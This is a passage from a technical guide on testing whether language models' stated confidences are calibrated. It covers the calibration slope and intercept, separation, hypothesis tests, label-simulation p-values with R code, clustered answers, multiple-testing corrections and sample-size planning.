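Here d is the shift for answers at 77% confidence, and a calibrated model has d = 0 and slope b = 1. The fit gives d = −0.58 (standard error 0.21), so the fitted accuracy at 77% confidence is 65%. The correlation between d and the slope is only 0.08. If the offset is left out, the fitted constant is 0.63. A calibrated model would have a constant of 1.21, so comparing 0.63 with 0 will lead to the wrong conclusion.

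Centring does not change the fitted line, the slope, or the slope's standard error. Only more answers, or answers over a wider range of confidence, make the slope more precise.

### Does the slope measure calibration?

In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) argue that the name "calibration slope" is misleading and that the field should retire it. Of the 40 papers they reviewed from 2016 and 2017 that used the slope, 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. In a reanalysis of a published example, they found that the slope correlated at 0.95 with the c-statistic and at 0.016 with calibration-in-the-large. The c-statistic measures discrimination. For a language model, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

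The regression equation supports the first half of their case. If we add 1 to every logit of a calibrated model, its 60% answers become 80% answers and its 90% answers become 96% answers. The model is now badly overconfident, but the slope is still 1 and the whole error appears in the intercept, because moving all the points sideways by the same amount doesn't tilt the line.

The running example also shows the link between the slope and discrimination. The model's c-statistic is 0.57, but a calibrated model with the same stated confidences would have a c-statistic of 0.67. When the confidences are fixed, a weaker relation between confidence and correctness lowers both the slope and the c-statistic. The two are still different quantities, because doubling every logit halves the slope but doesn't change the order of the answers or the c-statistic. The slope measures one part of calibration,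 which is whether the confidences are spread out by the right amount for the model's discrimination.

Reporting the calibration slope alone is risky in practice. In their review *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* (2020), Stevens and Poppe found that 17 of 33 validation papers used the slope as their only measure of calibration. They also note that the paper often cited as its origin used the term "spread", which is arguably a better name. Reporting the mean calibration intercept alongside the slope addresses most of their objection.

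### Few confidence levels, and claims of certainty

Clinical risk models usually produce a different probability for each patient, but language models often repeat a handful of round numbers, and some give nearly every answer the same confidence. If all answers have 90% confidence, s is 0 in the formula for the standard error and the slope cannot be estimated. If 97 answers have 90% and three have 60%, the software will report a slope, but the estimate depends on those three answers, and its standard error for a calibrated model is about 0.7. The mean calibration intercept can still be estimated in both cases. With one confidence level, it is the logit of accuracy minus the logit of confidence, so a model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an intercept of −0.81. An evaluator should count the answers at each confidence level before fitting anything, and leave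 out the slope if almost all the answers share one level.

Confidences of exactly 0 or 1 cause a different problem because their logits are infinite. The usual fix is clipping, which replaces 100% with a slightly lower value, and the value chosen can determine the slope. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 at 100% confidence and gets 48 right.

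| 100% replaced by | Slope | Mean calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| 99.9% | 0.32 | −0.20 to −0.25 |
| 99.9999% | 0.14 | −0.23 |

The slope falls by a factor of four across the rows, although the answers are the same in each. The intercept barely moves and is about −0.23 with either of the two tighter clips. Clipping also replaces the model's claim of certainty, which the two wrong answers at 100% have already refuted, with a weaker claim. If the model states whole percentages, 99.5% is a defensible replacement for 100%, because any confidence of 99.5% or more rounds to 100%. It gives a slope of 0.46 here. Ebrahim clips at one in a million, far closer to certainty, and records how many predictions lie that close to 0 or 1. An evaluation of a language model should report the same count and the clipping value, and include a refit with a second value to check whether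 the slope changes much.

Linear regression needs no clipping, because it uses confidence itself instead of the logit. Khallaf and Sharoff regress correctness on confidence for classifiers that label sentences as simple or complex, and they call the coefficient the calibration slope. Its ideal value is also 1, but it isn't comparable to the logistic slope. In the running example, the linear slope is 0.52 and the logistic slope is 0.38. Khallaf and Sharoff's summary of metrics equates a slope below 1 with underconfidence, but their appendix equates it with overconfidence. The appendix is closer to correct, because a slope below 1 means that accuracy rises more slowly than confidence, though whether the model is overconfident on average also depends on the intercept.

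### Separation

The slope also has no finite estimate under complete separation, when confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose every wrong answer has a confidence below 65% and every right answer has one above it. A steeper curve centered at 65% always fits these data better, so the estimate grows until the software stops, usually with a huge slope and an even larger standard error. In quasi-complete separation, right and wrong answers overlap only at the boundary, and the slope is still infinite. Separation is especially likely in small evaluations of accurate models. For example, the data are separated if a model gets 29 of 30 answers right and its one error has the lowest confidence.

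In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on 200 patients who had one of four blistering diseases affecting the mouth. They gave the models each patient's clinical details and a photograph, and asked for a probability for each disease and a separate confidence rating of low, moderate or high. Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%. For three of the four diseases, Claude's probabilities were higher for every patient with the disease than for any patient without it. They reported quasi-complete separation and did not interpret Claude's slope or intercept.

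The confidence ratings show a similar pattern. Claude was right on 22% of its 18 low-confidence answers, 98% of its 94 moderate ones and all 88 high ones, so 14 of its 16 errors had the low rating. The prompt defined moderate confidence as 50% to 79%, so 98% accuracy suggests underconfidence. Claude's ECE was 0.25, three times Gemini's 0.08, and it had no usable slope, even though its confidence was more useful than Gemini's for finding errors. An evaluator who finds separation should report it and show accuracy by confidence level, because a missing slope could otherwise look like a failed evaluation.

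The mean calibration intercept usually stays finite under separation because, with the slope fixed at 1, it is infinite only when the model gets every answer right or every answer wrong.

### What penalties and priors cost

Penalised regression keeps the estimates finite by penalising extreme coefficients. Firth's penalty is a common choice for separated data. With a single confidence level, it is equivalent to adding half a right answer and half a wrong one to the data. If a model gets 50 out of 50 right at 90% confidence, the penalised accuracy is 50.5/51, or 99%, and the mean calibration intercept is 2.4 instead of infinity.

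The penalty also makes the fitted number of right answers differ from the observed number. Ebrahim, who uses Firth's penalty to build risk models, corrects this by refitting the intercept afterwards, and a penalised recalibration fit needs the same step if its intercept is to describe average confidence. Standard software can also limit the analysis. Abou-Bakr and colleagues used Firth's method in a separate regression comparing the accuracy of Claude and Gemini, but their version could not account for both models having answered the same cases.

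Bayesian fitting replaces the penalty with a prior, a distribution describing which slopes are plausible before the data come in. The drawback is that the estimate depends on the choice of prior. In the running example, the unpenalised slope is 0.38. A normal prior centred on 1 moves the estimate to about 0.56 if its standard deviation is 0.5, and to about 0.44 if its standard deviation is 1. Centring the narrower prior on 0, as general-purpose software often does, gives about 0.27. The prior therefore biases the result towards finding the model calibrated if it is centred on 1, and towards finding its confidences too spread out if it is centred on 0.

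With 100 answers and no separation, these differences are smaller than the slope's standard error. When the data are separated, they establish only that the slope is steep, and the estimate depends largely on the penalty or prior. The evaluator should therefore choose the prior before scoring the answers and also report the slope under a second prior.

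## Getting a p-value that holds with few items

The running example has a mean calibration intercept of −0.52, a slope of 0.38 and an ECE of 0.10. Each test below gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the model is calibrated. The tests differ in how they combine the residuals y − c (label minus stated confidence).

### The tests on one set of answers

The simplest test compares the number of right answers with the number expected. If the model is calibrated, the expected number is Σc and its variance is Σc(1−c), so

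z = (Σy − Σc) / √(Σc(1−c)).

In the running example, the test statistic is (65 − 75)/√17.5 = −2.39, and the two-sided p-value from the normal distribution is 0.017. This test covers only mean calibration.

The Cox recalibration test, the joint test of intercept 0 and slope 1, can be computed in three ways. The evaluator compares each result with a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom.

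The *score test* does not require fitting a regression. It uses the sum of the residuals, −10, and the sum of each residual times its logit, −15.7. Scaling both by the variances and covariance they would have if the model were calibrated gives a test statistic of 11.26, with p = 0.004.

The *likelihood ratio test* compares how probable the observed labels are under the stated confidences and under the fitted line. The log-likelihoods are −68.46 and −64.04. Twice their difference is 8.84, which gives p = 0.012.

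The *Wald test* measures how far the jointly fitted intercept (0.17) and slope (0.38) are from 0 and 1 respectively, allowing for their standard errors and correlation. The test statistic is 10.42, with p = 0.005. Under separation the fitted slope is infinite, so the Wald test can't be used, but the score test still works.

A likelihood ratio test of the slope alone compares the fit with a free slope to the fit with the slope held at 1. The statistic is 3.5 on 1 degree of freedom (p = 0.06), so the evidence that the confidences are too spread out is weaker than the evidence that they are too high.

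*Spiegelhalter's test* starts from the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. The running example has a Brier score of 0.237, and a calibrated model with the same confidences would average 0.175. The standardized difference is

Z = Σ(y−c)(1−2c) / √(Σ(1−2c)²c(1−c)) = 3.12,

with p = 0.002. As *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) notes, the factor 1−2c makes confident predictions count most. A residual at 90% confidence has four times the weight of one at 60%. The factor changes sign at 50%, so equal overconfidence at 30% and 70% cancels out and the test misses it.

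The *Hosmer-Lemeshow test* groups the answers, here by confidence level. Each group adds (O − E)²/(nc(1−c)) to the statistic, where O and E are the observed and expected numbers of right answers, n is the number of answers in the group and c is their confidence. The four groups add 0.17, 0.43, 2.25 and 9.00, for a total of 11.85. With 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.019. Three quarters of the total comes from the 25 answers at 90% confidence.

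ECE has no standard reference distribution. The observed ECE of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average for a calibrated model, which gives a p-value of about 0.09 under a normal approximation.

| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence against accuracy | z = −2.39 | 0.017 |
| Intercept 0 and slope 1, score | 11.26 | 0.004 |
| Intercept 0 and slope 1, likelihood ratio | 8.84 | 0.012 |
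| Intercept 0 and slope 1, Wald | 10.42 | 0.005 |
| Spiegelhalter | Z = 3.12 | 0.002 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, 4 groups | 11.85 | 0.019 |
| ECE, 4 bins | 0.10 | about 0.09 |

### Why versions of one test disagree

Some of these differences are expected, because the tests detect different kinds of miscalibration. But the three versions of the joint test have the same hypothesis, and their p-values still differ by a factor of three.

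Most of the disagreement between the three tests comes from the 90% group. A calibrated model would get 2.5 of those 25 answers wrong on average, with a variance of 2.25, and this model got 7 wrong. The score test compares the excess with that variance. The Wald test uses the variance implied by the fitted line, which puts the group's accuracy at 73% and the variance at 4.9, and it measures distance in the intercept and slope instead of in counts. The likelihood ratio test uses neither variance. The two variances would be almost equal, and the three results would nearly coincide, if there were thousands of answers and the miscalibration were small, but here there are only 100 answers and the gap is large.

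An evaluator who runs several tests and reports the smallest p-value rejects a calibrated model whenever any of the tests does. For a calibrated model, the mean test and a test of the slope are nearly independent, so reporting whichever is significant at the 5% level raises the false rejection rate to about 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Choosing among three versions of the joint test raises it less because they usually agree, but they disagree in borderline cases, when an evaluator is most tempted to choose.

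It is safest to choose one test before scoring the answers. The score test is a good default for the joint hypothesis because it requires no fitting and can always be computed. An evaluator who wants several tests can use the smallest p-value as the test statistic and simulate its distribution for a calibrated model. Ebrahim does this for a test that produces two p-values from the same data.

The version of a test can also affect whether it is valid. In a simulation before the main study, Ebrahim found that the likelihood ratio form of Stukel's test, which looks for bends in the calibration curve, rejected too often when only a few predicted risks were above 50%. The score form did not, so Ebrahim used it in the main study.

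### Where the usual approximations fail

All the p-values in the table rely on a normal or chi-square approximation that improves as the number of answers grows. A set of 100 can be large enough. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, simulated clinical risks and tested calibrated predictions on samples of 100, 250 and 1,000 patients, with 2,500 repetitions. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test with ten groups, the likelihood ratio test and a mean calibration test whose p-value came from simulation all rejected close to 5% of the time.

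But those risks were centred on 50%, and about two thirds of them were between 27% and 73%. Language models' confidences tend to be much higher. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models grade students' science answers, and 86% of the stated confidences and token probabilities were above 80%.

High confidences make the approximations worse because they leave few expected errors. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 99% confidence and gets two wrong. The mean test gives z = −2.13 and p = 0.033, so an evaluator would reject calibration at the 5% level. But a calibrated model would get two or more wrong 8.9% of the time, so the test wrongly rejects calibration more often than the intended 5%.

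The Hosmer-Lemeshow test has the same weakness. In *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) work through a three-class version on a toy set of 30 items and get a statistic of 25.3. A single cell with three observed cases and 0.4 expected contributes 16.9 of that total. They warn against using the test on such small samples and cite experiments in which it had satisfactory power with more than 400 items.

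Confidence intervals for accuracy have a similar problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that many current benchmarks are small. MLE-bench has 75 machine learning competitions, LiveBench averages 55 examples per task, and FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three. They simulated models whose true accuracy was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval, which is accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. A test based on this interval would give false alarms 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely, but the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did well.

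The standard interval has trouble with few items partly because it estimates its variance from the sample, and that estimate is zero if the model gets every question right. The mean calibration test avoids this problem by calculating its variance from the stated confidences. A t-test on the residuals reintroduces the problem by estimating the variance from the sample. In the running example, the t-test gives t = −2.09 and p = 0.039, while the mean calibration test gives p = 0.017.

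No published study seems to measure how often these tests reject calibrated language model confidences on sets of fewer than 200 items. Ebrahim measured the tests' false alarm rates mainly on sets of 1,000 or more simulated patients. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measures false alarm rates in small AI evaluations, but for tests that compare scores rather than tests of calibration. With so little evidence about the approximations, an evaluator with a small set should use a method that doesn't need them.

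### Label simulation

The null hypothesis fixes the probability that each answer is right, so a computer can generate as many results from a calibrated model as the evaluator wants. The procedure works with any statistic:

1. Choose a statistic for which larger values mean worse calibration, and compute it on the real labels.
2. For each answer, draw an artificial label that is 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise. Keep the confidences as they are.
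3. Compute the statistic on the artificial labels, including any choice of bins that depends on the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of simulated values at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

In R, with conf and y holding the confidences and labels, the test for ECE with one bin per confidence level is:

```
ece <- function(y) sum(abs(tapply(y - conf, conf, sum))) / length(y)
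sim <- replicate(9999, ece(rbinom(length(conf), 1, conf)))
p   <- (1 + sum(sim >= ece(y) - 1e-9)) / 10000
```

*Calibration Tests Beyond Classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) explains why this works. A model is calibrated exactly when its predictions paired with real labels have the same distribution as its predictions paired with labels drawn from them. So if the model is calibrated and the answers are independent, the real label set is one more draw like the B artificial ones, and its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, apart from ties. The chance that it is among the top 5% is therefore at most 5%, regardless of the number of answers.

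The 1 in the formula counts the real data as one of the draws. Without it, the p-value can be exactly 0, and the test can reject a calibrated model slightly more often than intended. With 100 simulations, for example, the plain proportion is 5% or less when at most five simulated values are at least as large as the real one. This happens for a calibrated model 6 times in 101, or 5.9% of the time.

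Ties between simulated and real values matter more, because a small set with a few confidence levels can produce only a limited number of values. The procedure in Silva Filho and colleagues' survey counts only simulated values strictly greater than the real one. If a model got seven of the first section's ten answers at 90% confidence right, its one-sided p-value would be 1.3%, the chance of getting six or fewer right. But a calibrated model gets seven or fewer right 7.0% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would reject too often.

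The effect is large in the running example, where a calibrated model has a 0.13 chance of an ECE of 0.10 or more but only a 0.07 chance of an ECE strictly above 0.10. Rounding error can make a tied value come out slightly too low to be counted, so the code above subtracts a tiny tolerance from the real value.

With enough simulations, the p-values for the running example settle at the following values:

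| Test | Approximation | Label simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence against accuracy | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Joint test, score | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Joint test, likelihood ratio | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, 4 groups | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| ECE, 4 bins | about 0.09 | 0.13 |

The approximations are good here, except for ECE. Simulation gives both versions of the joint test the right size, but their results still differ because they are different statistics, so the evaluator must choose one in advance.

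The number of simulations, B, determines the precision of the p-value. With B = 999, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, and with B = 9,999 it is about 0.002. For 100 answers and a simple statistic, 9,999 simulations take seconds at most.

Binned errors such as ECE are biased upwards, and their bootstrap intervals are misleading. ECE can still give a valid test if the p-value comes from simulated labels, because the simulated values contain the same bias. This weakens one argument for replacing ECE. The argument for using the intercept and slope instead then depends on their power to detect miscalibration and how well they describe it.

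The guarantee covers only the full null hypothesis. A test of the slope alone leaves the intercept free, so the stated confidences no longer determine each answer's probability of being correct. The evaluator can shift the confidences by the fitted intercept and simulate from the shifted values, but the p-value is then approximate.

### Consistency resampling

Consistency resampling works like label simulation, except that it redraws the predictions with replacement before drawing the labels, so some predictions appear more than once and others not at all.

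*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) tested this method with ECE as the statistic. It used 10,000 simulated data sets, each with 250 predictions over ten classes, and drew the labels from the predicted probabilities so that the model was calibrated. The test rejected calibration more often than its nominal level allowed, because it underestimated the p-value on average. The paper gives the rejection rates only in a plot and describes the test as unreliable. In further experiments, the p-values became less reliable as the number of classes grew.

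The likely reason is that resampling repeats some predictions, and the copies always share a bin. With ten classes, there are so many possible bins that most of the original predictions are nearly alone in theirs, so noise makes the ECE large. In the resampled sets, the copies' noise partly averages out, so the ECEs come out too small and the real one looks extreme by comparison.

With right-or-wrong labels and only a few confidence levels, each bin holds many answers, so the problem should be much milder. Keeping the confidences fixed is still better, because it is simpler and gives a valid test. Software documentation often uses the name "consistency resampling" or "consistency sampling" without much detail, so an evaluator should check whether the code redraws the predictions.

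### Wrong answers given with certainty

A single wrong answer at 100% confidence is enough to reject the null hypothesis without any calculation, because the null gives that error zero probability, but the tests can miss it. An answer at 100% adds nothing to the variance in the mean test, and its logit is infinite, so the score and likelihood ratio tests fail or depend on clipping. Label simulation can also return a large p-value if the statistic is the mean or ECE, because one such error among 100 answers barely changes either. The evaluator should therefore check for wrong answers at 100% and right answers at 0% before running any test.

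Confidences of exactly 1 can be very common. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also measured confidence as agreement among five samples, and all five agreed in 89.5% of cases. The majority verdicts were right only 69% to 78% of the time on average, so many of the unanimous ones were wrong. Agreement among five samples is not a literal claim of certainty, so rejecting it as one tells the evaluator little.

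Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 100% confidence and gets two wrong. It is more useful to test whether two errors are too many for a model that is nearly certain. This test requires replacing 100% with a slightly lower probability, and the p-value depends heavily on which one is used.

| 100% replaced by | Chance of two or more wrong |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.089 |
| 99.5% | 0.026 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 |

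If the model states whole percentages, the evaluator can treat 100% as 99.5%, the lowest value that rounds to it. The evaluator should choose the substitute value before scoring, and report how many answers were given at 100% and how many of those were wrong. Testing the remaining answers separately shows whether the problem is limited to answers given at 100%.

### Repeated samples and shared sources

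Label simulation draws each label separately, so it is valid only if the answers are independent. Evaluations often break this assumption by including several responses to one question, several questions about one passage, or several variants of one problem. If a model misunderstands a passage, for example, it may get every question about it wrong.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on accuracy with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws of problems. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that assumed independence did not get wider, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

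The *design effect* describes how much dependence inflates the variance. With m answers per source and a correlation ρ between answers from the same source, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For a calibration test, ρ is the correlation between residuals, which may be lower than the correlation in correctness if the confidences already reflect how hard each source is. Suppose the 100 answers in the running example were four samples from each of 25 questions. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so z shrinks from −2.39 to −2.39/√2.5 = −1.51 and the p-value rises from 0.017 to 0.13. If the four samples were always right or wrong together, the p-value would be 0.23.

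The simplest solution is to test one response per question, chosen at random or by a rule fixed in advance. This discards data, but much of that data is repetitive. *ThinkJev* (2026) sets a confidence threshold above which an application can accept a model's answers without further checks. It similarly counts all variants of a template as one observation and scales the number of errors to match.

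An evaluator who wants to keep all the answers can estimate ρ from earlier results on similar questions and divide z by the square root of the design effect. Qiu widened accuracy intervals this way, using separate pilot data, and brought their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets with few sources. The correction matters less for some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, where the repositories accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results.

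Resampling whole sources is the usual alternative, and it needs no earlier data. But it can only use the differences among the sources in the set. In Qiu's experiments, intervals built this way covered the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With two repositories, coverage was 53%, and with one it was zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that standard errors adjusted for clustering failed on small sets.

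The choice of what to resample also matters. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues resampled whole students to get intervals for ECE, which accounts for similarity among each student's answers. One of their data sets has 8,392 responses but only four questions. The intervals for that data set describe how ECE would vary if other students answered the same four questions, but they give little information about new questions.

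Label simulation can also bound the effect of dependence between answers. The evaluator runs it twice, first drawing a separate random number for each answer, then drawing one random number for all answers from the same source. In both runs, an answer counts as correct if its random number is below its confidence. The second run represents the strongest possible positive dependence for the mean test. If both runs reject calibration, dependence cannot explain the result. If only the first does, the conclusion depends on ρ.

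### Many models and many subtasks

Testing many models or subtasks produces false alarms even when each test is valid. Boie and colleagues evaluated six models on 20 medical specialties, with 100 questions in each specialty. Testing each model on each specialty at the 5% level would require 120 tests, and if every model were calibrated, about six of those tests would wrongly reject calibration.

Small subtasks make this hard to avoid. Bowyer and colleagues argue that each subtask needs its own analysis because questions from different subtasks don't form a uniform sample. A calibration test doesn't need the questions to be alike, because the null hypothesis gives each answer its own probability of being correct. The evaluator can therefore test the whole set first, by adding up the subtasks' statistics and simulating all the labels together, to get one p-value for the hypothesis that the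 model is calibrated on every subtask.

To find out which subtasks are miscalibrated, the evaluator has to correct for the number of tests. The *Bonferroni* correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. It works however the tests depend on each other, which is important when several models answer the same questions and an error in the answer key affects them all. With 120 tests, the threshold is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The smallest p-value that B label simulations can produce is 1/(B + 1), so the evaluator needs at least 2,399 simulations to reach the threshold, and preferably many more.

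The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure, which Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used for their comparisons, is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and rejects the first k hypotheses. Suppose five subtasks have p-values of 0.004, 0.017, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. Bonferroni rejects only the first, because its threshold is 0.01. Benjamini-Hochberg rejects the first three, because the third p-value equals its threshold of 0.03. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related, which is usually plausible for models that answer the same questions.

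An evaluator needs no correction if they fix the order of the tests in advance and stop at the first one that does not reject. *ThinkJev* tests its confidence thresholds this way, from the strictest to the loosest. An evaluator with one main model could test that model first and the others in order of importance, each at the full 5% level. But if the first test does not reject, the evaluator cannot declare any later model miscalibrated, however small its p-value.

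## How many items a calibration test needs

A valid p-value limits false alarms, but a test can still miss real miscalibration if the evaluation set is too small. An evaluator can estimate the number of answers needed in five steps:

1. State the smallest miscalibration worth detecting, such as a 10-point gap between mean confidence and accuracy, or a calibration slope of 0.5.
2. Assume a distribution of confidences.
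3. Work out the standard error of the estimate for a set of n answers.
4. Solve for the n that gives the desired power.
5. Check that n by simulation.

The second step is easier for language models than for clinical risk models. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) call it perhaps the most difficult part of planning a clinical study, because the predictions depend on patients not yet recruited. A language model can answer a pilot set of questions in minutes, and researchers can see how its confidences are distributed without grading the answers.

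### The two formulas

Suppose the evaluator wants 80% power at the 5% level. A two-sided test rejects when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from its ideal value. For the estimate to land beyond that point 80% of the time, its mean must be 0.84 standard errors further out. The true departure must therefore be 2.80 standard errors, and 2.80² is about 7.85.

For the mean test, the estimate is accuracy minus mean confidence. If the model is calibrated, an answer with confidence c has variance c(1−c), so the estimate has variance v/n, where v is the average of c(1−c). Setting a gap of d equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

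n = 7.85 · v / d².

In the running example, v is (0.24 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09)/4 = 0.175. Detecting a 10-point gap requires 7.85 × 0.175/0.01, or about 140 answers. Detecting a 5-point gap requires four times as many, about 550.

The slope's standard error is 1/(s√W), where s is the weighted standard deviation of the logits and W is the sum of the weights. For a calibrated model, each answer's weight is c(1−c), so W is n · v. The variance of the estimated slope is then 1/(n · v · s²), and detecting a true slope of b needs

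n = 7.85 / (v · s² · (1 − b)²).

Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) derive this variance for clinical models in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*. They also derive the variance of the mean calibration intercept, which is 1/(n · v).

With the running example's confidences, s is 0.59 and v · s² is 0.061, so detecting a slope of 0.5 takes about 520 answers. With 100 answers, the slope's standard error for a calibrated model is 0.41, and the test has 80% power only if the slope is at least 1.14 below the ideal of 1, or −0.14 at most. At a slope of −0.14, the model's more confident answers are slightly less likely to be correct. The mean test with 100 answers has 80% power to detect a gap of about 12 points.

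An evaluator who doesn't know the distribution of confidences can use a shortcut from Pavlou and colleagues, which needs only the expected accuracy p and the c-statistic C. For a calibrated model, the slope's variance is roughly

(1/n) · [1 / (2p(1−p)z²) + 2],

where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability C. A calibrated model with the running example's confidences has 75% accuracy and a c-statistic of 0.67, so the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.40 at n = 100, almost the same as the full formula.

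### Checking the answer by simulation

Both formulas use the variance that the outcomes would have if the model were calibrated. But the evaluator is planning for a model that isn't. If accuracy is 10 points below confidence at every level in the running example, the average variance of the outcomes is 0.215 instead of 0.175. The rejection threshold (the 1.96) depends on the calibrated variance, but the scatter of the estimate around the true gap (the 0.84) depends on the real one. The corrected formula is

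n = (1.96√v + 0.84√v₁)² / d²,

where v₁ is the real variance. It gives 146 answers for the 10-point gap and 570 for the 5-point gap.

For the slope, the correction instead lowers the requirement, from 520 items to about 440 if we work from the accuracies that a slope of 0.5 would produce. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern for clinical models in *External validation of clinical prediction models*. For a given precision, they needed 2,430 patients if the true slope was 1, 2,141 if it was 0.9 and 1,900 if it was 0.8. Assuming a slope of 1 is therefore the cautious choice.

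Simulation handles these corrections automatically, along with the fact that the number of right answers is a whole number. In R, the power of the mean test against a uniform 10-point gap with 140 answers is:

```
conf  <- rep(c(.6, .7, .8, .9), each = 35)
truth <- conf - .10
stat  <- function(y) abs(sum(y - conf))
null  <- replicate(9999, stat(rbinom(length(conf), 1, conf)))
alt   <- replicate(9999, stat(rbinom(length(conf), 1, truth)))
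cut   <- sort(null, decreasing = TRUE)[500]
mean(alt > cut + 1e-9)
```

The power is about 74%, not 80%. A calibrated model would miss its expected total by ten or more about 5.4% of the time, so a test at the 5% level can reject calibration only when the miss is at least 11. With 160 answers, the power is about 83%. The evaluator can change `truth` to plan for a different fault, or `stat` to plan for a different test.

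*Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2023) gives a rough guide to when large-sample approximations are adequate. It studies two tests based on the running total of the residuals, added up in order of predicted risk. The p-values were acceptable once the sum of c(1−c) over all items reached about 30, and in smaller samples the tests rejected too rarely. With the running example's confidences, the sum reaches 30 at 171 answers.

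If answers share a source, the evaluator also has to multiply n by the design effect.

### A model that mostly says 90% to 99%

The table applies the two simple formulas to the running example and to two more confident models, each of which divides its answers equally among the levels shown.

| | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 90%, 95%, 99% | 95%, 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average c(1−c) | 0.175 | 0.049 | 0.038 |
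| Weighted standard deviation of logits | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Answers needed for a 10-point gap | 137 | 39 | 30 |
| Answers needed for a 5-point gap | 549 | 154 | 120 |
| Standard error of slope, 100 answers | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.98 |
| Answers needed for a slope of 0.5 | 518 | 1,580 | 12,300 |

High confidence makes the mean test more powerful. A calibrated model rarely errs when its confidence is 95%, so a few extra errors stand out. The simple formula underestimates the number of answers needed here, because overconfidence raises the variance by a large proportion. For the model in the middle column, the corrected formula gives 54 and 190 answers instead of 39 and 154. With 54 answers, a calibrated model would make only about three errors, so the evaluator should rely on simulation.

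The slope gets harder to test. The logits of the model in the middle column are slightly more spread out than those in the running example, but each answer carries less than a third as much information. Correcting for the real accuracies lowers the number of items needed from 1,580 to about 1,100, still far more than most small evaluations have. For a model whose stated confidence is always either 95% or 97%, the slope is untestable in practice.

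This matters less than it may seem, because a slope of 0.5 has little effect on the accuracies of the model in the middle column. If its average confidence matches its overall accuracy, it is right 92.1% of the time at 90% confidence, 94.4% at 95% and 97.5% at 99%, so no level is off by more than about two points. In the running example, the same slope, again with average confidence matching overall accuracy, gives accuracies of 67%, 72%, 77% and 83%, which are off by up to seven points. The evaluator should therefore convert a slope into accuracies before deciding whether it is worth detecting.

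### Clinical evidence on sample size

Clinical guidelines usually state sample sizes in events, meaning patients who have the outcome. The rarer of the two outcomes limits how much information a sample provides, so for a language model an "event" is a wrong answer if accuracy is above 50% and a right answer if it is below. The common rule of at least 100 events and 100 non-events would require about 400 answers from a calibrated model with the running example's confidences, and about 1,900 from the one whose confidences are 90%, 95% or 99%.

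Snell and colleagues tested the rule on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot that about 22% of the patients had. They assumed the model was calibrated, drew its logits from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.47, and simulated 1,000 validation studies of each size. With 461 patients and about 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the slope had an average width of 0.46, so a typical interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2. With 922 patients and about 200 events, the average width was 0.33. Reducing it to 0.2 required 2,430 patients and 531 events.

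With the same number of events, a language model's calibration slope would usually be less precise than a clinical model's, because clinical predictions are rarely confined to the range from 60% to 90%. For the running example's confidences, 400 answers with about 100 errors would give an interval for the slope about 0.80 wide. In further simulations by Snell and colleagues, with a logit standard deviation of only 0.2, the interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. The spread of the logits hardly affected the precision of the mean calibration intercept.

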